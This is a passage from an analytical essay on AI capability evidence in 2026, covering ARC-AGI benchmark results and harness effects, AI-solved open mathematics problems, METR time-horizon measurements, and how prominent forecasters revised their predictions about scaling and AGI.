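Tests also saturate, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, ten entries from June to November 2026 all have a score of 98.5% on the oldest test in the series. Even before saturation, scores are poor evidence that progress has slowed or sped up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has the equal-sized units of a temperature scale.

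### The ARC-AGI series

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorised answers help little. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the series, the organisers report record scores only on puzzles they have not published.

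The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people. Two people who took the private part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people solved. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

Frontier models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% in December 2024 using a huge amount of compute at answer time. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, was released in March 2025, and Chollet and colleagues reported that May in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on it. *What General Intelligence Requires* treats this drop as its main example of non-transfer, arguing that compute can saturate a fixed test but the same weakness reappears on a harder one.

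That argument was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025). Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions that takes. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch.

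| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (May 2025) | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

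Each new version of ARC-AGI has lasted much less time against frontier models. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if one accepts the adapted setup. If scaling only saturated fixed tests, each new test should have lasted about as long as the one before.

ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could finish. To set a baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and the order in which moves had to be made. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra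 is AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules are fixed, and nothing in them happens by chance.

### One model, two setups

A setup, or harness, is the program that shows a game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard setup is the same for every company's model, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations.

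The choice of setup made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. These are some of GPT-6 Astra's scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapted setup than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

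OpenAI had raised the problem earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and published the result as *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize replied that only a uniform setup allows fair comparisons between companies.

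Treating GPT-5.6's 7.8% result as the limit of what it could learn would repeat the mistake of GPT-3's early critics, who blamed the model for failures caused by poor prompts. Supporters of the sufficiency claim generally allow for memory and tools, so the adapted setup is closer to what they predict, especially since its features are useful for any long task, not just games. ARC Prize reasonably counters that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too, because deciding what to write down is part of the task.

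Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates progress. TNW admits that its coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

### Scale, new methods or practice

RL and answer-time compute must account for most of the jump on ARC-AGI-1, because o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. The later gains are harder to attribute, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026 while its other methods also changed. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, the company credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the same pretrained model would have scored with the previous year's post-training.

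Practice may also have helped, since anyone can play 25 demonstration games and a developer could build many more like them. The leaderboard gives some reason to suspect that skill at one ARC test does not carry over to the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 83.9% of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.6% and Sonnet 72.4%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn new rules, two models with similar scores on it should not be about 70 points apart on another test of that ability. Some of the gap could come from different setups, which the leaderboard does not label.

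The leading models' speed on ARC-AGI-3 has two plausible explanations. The models may have become better at learning, or their developers may have become quicker at preparing them for whatever test is current. A test in a format that no developer has seen, given once to models whose training is finished, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would come close to a severe test if forecasts of the results were written down beforehand.

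### Open problems in mathematics

No model can memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems are the cleanest check against contamination. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had settled ten of them, including whether non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. On 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 more papers, in 372 groups of related results. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that they settled 90 of the top 500 open problems in a public ranking. The model usually worked from a single prompt,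 and each solution took about three hours' worth of compute on average.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by LessWrong forum contributor djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples, which a fast search could find without much understanding, made up only about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

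These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine answers they have already seen, though a proof can still draw on existing work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested the Navier–Stokes proof might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if he were right, his work could not explain hundreds of results in many branches of mathematics. Mathematicians also build on each other's techniques, so a proof that uses known techniques can be as new as most human proofs.

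Success rates are less clear than the counts of solved problems. In August, Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried. For the October release, the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems and reported 372 results, a rate of roughly 9%. It did not say which problems the agents failed to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that this information would have helped outsiders judge the technology's limits. If the failures were concentrated in a few fields, or in problems that need a new theory instead of a long argument, they would reveal more about generality than the successes do.

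A fixed list of problems shows what share of them AI has solved. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects unsolved problems, such as finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and supplies a program that checks any proposed answer. By August, AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. Raw counts can mislead, especially large ones. The public website Left to Solve reported 2,616 solved problems within days of its launch in November. But Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents had given a correct proof of a mistranslated version of the original problem.

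The August results also show that a model can have an ability that goes unnoticed because nobody has asked it to use it. Once people knew that Astra had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, they found that the older Sol and Fable models could prove it too, in an ordinary chat window. A developer who credited the result to Astra's extra training would therefore have been partly wrong.

Success in mathematics does not show how well a system would do in other fields. Mathematics suits present methods unusually well because a program can check proofs, so RL can reward correct ones automatically. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who found that gains from RL were large within the domain of training but often vanished outside it. People also chose the questions, so the results did not test whether a system can decide what is worth working on. In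 a related complaint, twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, signed an open letter warning that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry in mathematics without producing new techniques or questions.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's acceleration, uses a measure that applies to many kinds of work. It times skilled people on each task and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. The calculation fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

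P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, and usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The length of task that leading models can complete, or their time horizon, has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those human times would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI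 time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This measure has also become saturated. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 then succeeded on over 80% of the collection. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but that the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

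METR tried to fix this in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which presents new evidence on public models. They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America reports their main findings. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at judgement than at coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from the same autumn as the October mathematics release, and the contrast is the best evidence that the mathematical gains have not spread evenly.

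Records of real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Fitting METR's curve through the two groups, and treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
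| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon at OpenAI was far below the 12 hours that METR measured for an older model, but it doubled in about five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. Two data points can't support precise figures, particularly for tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, Naam also concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's graph imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them.

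METR had given a similar warning. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. A task that takes an experienced OpenAI researcher two hours is therefore probably harder than one that takes a newcomer two hours at METR. This difference explains some of the gap between the two sets of horizons, but not why reliability has improved so slowly. Results also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

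Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who conclude from the graph that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Software tasks alone can't support that conclusion. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### What sceptics can still ask for

Learning on the job is probably the most important ability that these tests leave out. METR's tasks require no earlier experience of the project, and an ARC-AGI-3 game takes far less time than a new employee's first week. *What General Intelligence Requires* reports that by early 2026 many systems could store and retrieve notes, but none updated its own parameters as it worked. Whether that matters is disputed. If a system with good notes improved as much over six months in a job as a person does, it would be odd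 to deny that it had learned. An evaluator could measure the improvement directly by placing a model and a new employee in the same role and comparing their work each month, without first deciding whether memory must be stored in the model's parameters.

Learning efficiency used to be the sceptics' most convincing test, and GPT-6 Astra has passed one version of it, ARC-AGI-3. Sceptics can reply that the benchmark counts only the actions taken during the game. Before playing, Astra had trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and perhaps on similar games. But people also arrive with years of experience and a head start from evolution, so it is hard to agree on a fair comparison. Sceptics who rely on this objection should say how much training data they would accept.

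Physical tasks are a clearer weakness. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, advances in language models up to early 2026 had not brought advances in controlling a body. How much this counts against a model's generality depends on the definition of general capability. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, which includes plumbing. If the definition covers only intellectual tasks, a model could meet it without being able to do physical work.

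ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has no fixed goal. METR's evaluation-design task is an early example of such a test, and models failed it completely. It also illustrates a drawback of tasks that aren't clear-cut, because the result depends on what a small group of METR employees considers useful.

### Five predictions that could fail

The five predictions in *What General Intelligence Requires* rest on a list of 23 requirements for general intelligence. The paper's author, Subhomoy Bakshi, argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. Symbol grounding, for example, means that a system's words are connected to the things they refer to. The predictions are:

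| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Better grounding will not bring better causal reasoning | Scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten model families within a year |
| Learning from others and working within institutions will go together more closely than either goes with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates just as strongly with learning from others, across at least ten models |
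| No single advance will bring proportional gains in physical and formal reasoning within one generation of models | One model gains on both, within a factor of two, without special training for either |
| Training that rewards agents for aligning their interests will improve cooperation | An ordinary model does as well over at least five evaluations |
| No single innovation will meet several requirements at once | One innovation brings significant gains on three requirements of at least two different kinds, and two independent groups review the result |

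The thresholds make the predictions much easier to check than a general claim that something is missing, but several would be unfair tests. Scores on most benchmarks rise together as models improve, which makes a single capabilities index possible, so a correlation above 0.7 could appear even if the two abilities were unrelated. Bakshi recognises that shared training data could have this effect and asks for comparisons between families of models, though different companies' models also learn from much of the same text. Saturation would bias the result the other way. If every family scored between 97% and 99% on both tests, chance would decide the ranking and the correlation would fall towards zero. The prediction about physical and formal reasoning has a similar flaw, because a model with near-perfect mathematics scores has no room for a proportional gain.

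More seriously, all five predictions could come true without refuting the sufficiency claim. They concern whether a model that gains one ability also gains another, or whether a particular kind of training helps. A supporter of scaling can accept that abilities do not transfer and still expect a large enough model, trained on enough kinds of data, to acquire each of them separately. To test that expectation, Bakshi would need a prediction about scale itself, such as that no model will reach a certain level of performance on unfamiliar causal problems by a given date or with a given amount of compute.

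## How prior beliefs shape the reading of results

In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, although it had reportedly taken almost five times as much compute. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents two readings of this result in a dialogue between invented characters. The Skeptic took it as a sign that performance was levelling off, while the Believer replied that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. The scores were consistent with both readings, and each character chose the one that fitted their existing view.

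Real people do this too, and many have left a dated record of what they thought. Comparing what they said before and after a result shows how much the evidence changed their views.

### Lakatos on changing a theory

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such replies. He described science as a contest between research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought this was normal and often sensible.

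Lakatos called an adjustment to a theory progressive if it predicts new facts and some of them turn out to be true. Astronomers who added an eighth planet to save Newton's mechanics made a progressive adjustment, because they then found Neptune. He called an adjustment degenerating if it only accounts for a failed prediction. His example was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society. When it came in Russia instead, they explained why, but the explanation led to no successful new predictions.

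The simplest check for scaling is whether someone announced a change to the theory before or after the result it explains. A change announced afterwards may be right, but it should get no credit until it predicts something else. Lakatos also warned that a degenerating programme can recover, so one bad excuse is only weak evidence against it.

### Two early forecasts

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted most of the case for scaling, including that loss would keep falling, perhaps to its floor, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about how quickly models would improve with compute. If making a model noticeably smarter took a hundred orders of magnitude more compute, the eventual gains would not matter in practice. nostalgebraist expected larger models to be more reliable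 at what models could already do but not to gain new abilities. They would be "highly impactful, but banal", and would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning.

The forecast about reasoning was badly wrong, since models were settling open problems in mathematics five years later. RL produced much of that improvement, though, and the essay gives a reason to expect that it might. nostalgebraist argued that prompting is a poor way to find out what a model can do, because pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text plausibly, not for being right. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller trained on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than it showed, or the extra size had achieved almost nothing. A good test would reward the model for using its abilities, as food at the end of a maze rewards a mouse, and RL does this.

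nostalgebraist wrote the draft in July 2021 and published it that November with a note withdrawing full endorsement. An addendum corrected the claim that no one knew how to test such models properly, because a paper from March had described a method. No embarrassing new model had forced the correction, which came more than a year before GPT-4.

Gwern's 2022 review included a long list of forecasts for the next two years, with verdicts added later in brackets. Gwern expected developers to stop adding parameters to their largest models and to train them on more text instead. The review also forecast that scaling would succeed next in video and audio generation, and that there might be a surprise in mathematics. These forecasts hold up well. Gwern also expected large vision models to become robust against images designed to fool them, and the verdict on that is "not yet proven". Another forecast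 was that continual learning would happen naturally in models that keep training. The verdict is that research strongly supports this but nobody uses it in practice, which protects the claim from being judged wrong without testing it.

Some of the forecasts were too vague to grade. Gwern predicted at least one development that nobody expected, which would probably come true in any two years of AI. Gwern also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars and never went back to grade that forecast, although Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024. Gwern defends the mistaken forecast about companies' fear of bad publicity by saying that shocks like ChatGPT are impossible to predict. That excuses Gwern for not foreseeing ChatGPT, but it doesn't justify being confident that companies would hold back.

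The review lists in advance what might stop scaling, including a recession, a war over Taiwan and hostility from other researchers. This is good practice because it leaves a supporter of scaling less room to invent excuses later.

### Critics and the models that followed

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in March 2022, Gary Marcus recommended combining neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning. Later that year he predicted that scaling would not reach AGI, and said it might fail for lack of data, for lack of compute, or because some important tasks might not improve with scale. On compute, he cited a manuscript's calculation that mastering BIG-Bench through scaling would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. His example of a task that might not improve was understanding implied meaning, such as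 knowing that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6%, and Marcus wrote that a ceiling of 80% on even one such task might be "game over for scaling".

The electricity estimate was far too high. By early 2025 the leading models were close to the maximum on many of BIG-Bench's hardest tasks, and no training run had used nearly that much power. The 80.6% was also only the best score of 2022, and it would be evidence of a ceiling only if larger models had failed to beat it. The central prediction has held so far, since nobody has built a system that most people would call AGI. But the prediction had no date, so only building such a system could have refuted it.

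In November 2026 Marcus said that companies no longer just enlarge their models but also surround them with conventional programs, and that they don't admit it, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). He considers this the hybrid he had recommended. A leak in March had exposed more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. One study estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

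Marcus recommended hybrids before companies built them, so he can fairly claim a successful prediction. The later claim that a harness is symbolic AI is weaker. As Infobae's columnist points out, the expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas in today's agents the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. The number of lines of code is weak evidence of which part does the reasoning. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard setup came from newer models inside the same harness.

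Marcus read the mathematical results of 2026 more carefully than his reputation might suggest. The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of synthetic data and the proof-checking program Lean, with no generality. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, which outsiders would need to know to decide between the two. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but argued that a general system would not have needed months of expert guidance. That is a good point about this proof, but it does not explain the October results, most of which came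 from a single prompt.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. They may have seen discussions of LeCun's remark, but they also handled variations on it. His larger position has changed little. He published a plan for AI based on world models in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and later left Meta to found a company that builds them. The failed prediction should lower confidence in his account of what text can teach. It is weaker evidence about whether language models can plan or control a body, which he also doubts.

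Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in *AI scaling myths* (June 2024) that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued that scaling laws predict loss, not new abilities, that developers were running short of good data, and that commercial pressure favoured smaller models. Six months later, the news seemed to prove them right. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised the mood as a belief that enlarging models no longer worked, because no laboratory had made a convincing leap since GPT-4. But in the essay Willison was recommending, Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl called it premature to declare model scaling dead. They did not treat weak evidence as confirmation of their own view, and the return of falling pretraining loss in 2026 suggests they were right not to.

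### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever's change of position counts for more than most because he led OpenAI's research during the years when it bet on scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. He said this before the results of 2026 were known, so his claim about the new age was a prediction.

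Those results support Sutskever only in part. Anthropic attributes many of its recent gains to better algorithms, as he would expect. But OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly just after he declared the age of scaling over, and OpenAI credits compute along with research. He allowed his dates a margin of a few years either way, which makes them hard to refute. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks Sutskever was early. Lambert argues that the best researchers were still the ones who could make an idea work on complicated infrastructure, and that good ideas are becoming much more valuable than good engineering only now that AI agents write the code.

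Sutskever also had an interest in research mattering as well as scale. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals spend, and could hardly compete if scale decided everything. But he may have founded the company because he already believed in research, so his interest does not show that the belief is insincere.

### Patel's change of mind

At the end of 2023, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right about language models. His main worry was data. In a dialogue he wrote, a character called the Skeptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than developers had.

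By June 2025, Patel was more worried about whether models could learn on the job. Patel (2025) compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected AGI in "the next decade or two". Some people hoped that an automated AI researcher would solve the learning problem, but he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI.

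Eleven months later, in November 2026, Patel accepted a version of that idea. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for this forecast. Critics had said that AI could prove theorems but not ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argued that AI research needs them even less, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and can find out by trying many recipes.

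Patel's new view does not follow from the tests he had set himself, since neither of his even bets mentioned mathematics. He had also once expected too much from a mathematical result. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), he recalled asking Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, whether a system that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson correctly answered in 2023 that it would be one more benchmark. In the June 2026 conversation, Patel asked whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

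In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel kept his old objection that poor learning limits what models can do at work, and he maintained that it is wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. But he changed his mind about whether this weakness would block automated research. The revision is also smaller than it looks, because he went from giving human-like learning an even chance by 2032 to expecting it by 2030, although his December 2025 estimate had been later.

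Other researchers saw the same results and changed their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development many times over with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so one result that was four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

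Kokotajlo and Erdil also made different predictions for 2027, so their views can soon be tested against each other. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. Patel and Erdil now disagree mostly about how fast it will get there.

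Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given AGI a 50% chance by 2028 for more than a decade. In November 2026 he raised this to 65%, Inc. Russia reported. By Bayes' rule, that change corresponds to evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it does not. The year's results were only moderately surprising to someone who had expected rapid progress all along. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complains that many people changed their forecasts that month after METR's report on Anthropic, although the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks they were correcting an earlier failure to update.

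### Wider hypotheses and harder tests

Supporters of scaling once talked mainly about pretraining and now include RL. Amodei said that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, concluded that this did not rewrite history. The list in Amodei's 2017 hypothesis did include an objective that can keep scaling, which covers RL, though outsiders know the list mainly from his later accounts.

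Patel's 2023 dialogue provides better evidence. The Believer argues that RL becomes practical once a model gets the right answer one time in a hundred, because training can reward that attempt and raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety. The Skeptic answers that nobody has shown that RL can increase a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI released its first reasoning model nine months later. By Lakatos's standard, this was a progressive change because people predicted the gains before they saw them.

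In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people were betting on agents trained from scratch in games and other environments. These agents became superhuman at the tasks they had practised but did not become generally capable. The scaling hypothesis therefore came to include reinforcement learning (RL) only in combination with pretraining.

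The success of one extension does not guarantee that the next will succeed. Patel complained in December 2025 that people were using the prestige of pretraining's smooth curves to support forecasts about RL, which had no comparable public curve. Supporters who want to count continual learning as scaling should say so before anyone achieves it.

Sceptics have changed their tests as often as supporters have changed their definitions. Patel observed in 2023 that many people explained GPT-4's performance as a kind of lookup table, but that no sceptic had predicted a lookup table could do so much. They fitted the explanation to the result afterwards. ARC Prize did better by making a prediction. When it announced o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, it said that o3 might score under 30% on its next test, which was then unreleased. The model scored 3%. Predicting this weakness was progressive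 by the same standard, even though later models quickly overcame it.

Patel has defended moving the goalposts in general. If he had been shown Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that his earlier idea of what work requires had been too narrow. This is reasonable, because if a model passes a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure, the test was bad. He also predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would again be saying AGI needed something more. He later forecast superintelligence by 2030, which contradicts that prediction.

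### Surveys of researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Writers often cite this as evidence that the field rejects the claim that scaling is sufficient.

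The 76% figure is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or lower, not the probability that scaling will fail. Someone who gives scaling a 25% chance would answer "unlikely". If all of the 76% gave it that chance and everyone else gave it 75%, the average would be 37%. The question also did not specify what "current approaches" include. Sutskever could have answered "unlikely" because he expects a few new ideas to be needed, and LeCun because he expects a different architecture to be needed. Academics have less access to the largest models than company researchers do, but also less financial stake in the answer. The respondents answered before the results of 2026, so asking them again would show how much those results changed their minds.

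A later survey covered a question that is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, whose first results appeared in November 2025, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 60%. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later. This early success suggests that many experts expected slower progress in mathematics, though it doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong. Nor does it show that they are also too cautious about general capability, which depends on much more than proofs.

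### What spending reveals

When companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the people who know most are confident in scaling, because a huge investment can make sense even to people who expect it to fail. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a project that would be worth $5 trillion if it worked. The investment makes sense at any chance of success above 2%. If a rival's success would also cost the company $5 trillion, and the company could avoid that loss only by succeeding itself, the threshold falls to 1%.

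Cautious spending can also hide a strong belief. Amodei gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, yet Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's spending did not fully reflect this. This is because a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year has to buy compute long before it knows next year's sales, so it could go bankrupt if growth arrived a year late.

What companies buy may be better evidence of their expectations than how much they spend. Patel argued in 2025 that laboratories would not be paying for so many practice environments if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He acknowledged the objection that teaching a common skill once during training is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer, but thought it applied to too few of the skills that real jobs need.

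Forecasters have interests as well. Marcus told Entrala, the interviewer whom Infobae quotes, that a simple story makes it easier to raise money. The same applies to sceptics who raise money for alternatives to language models.

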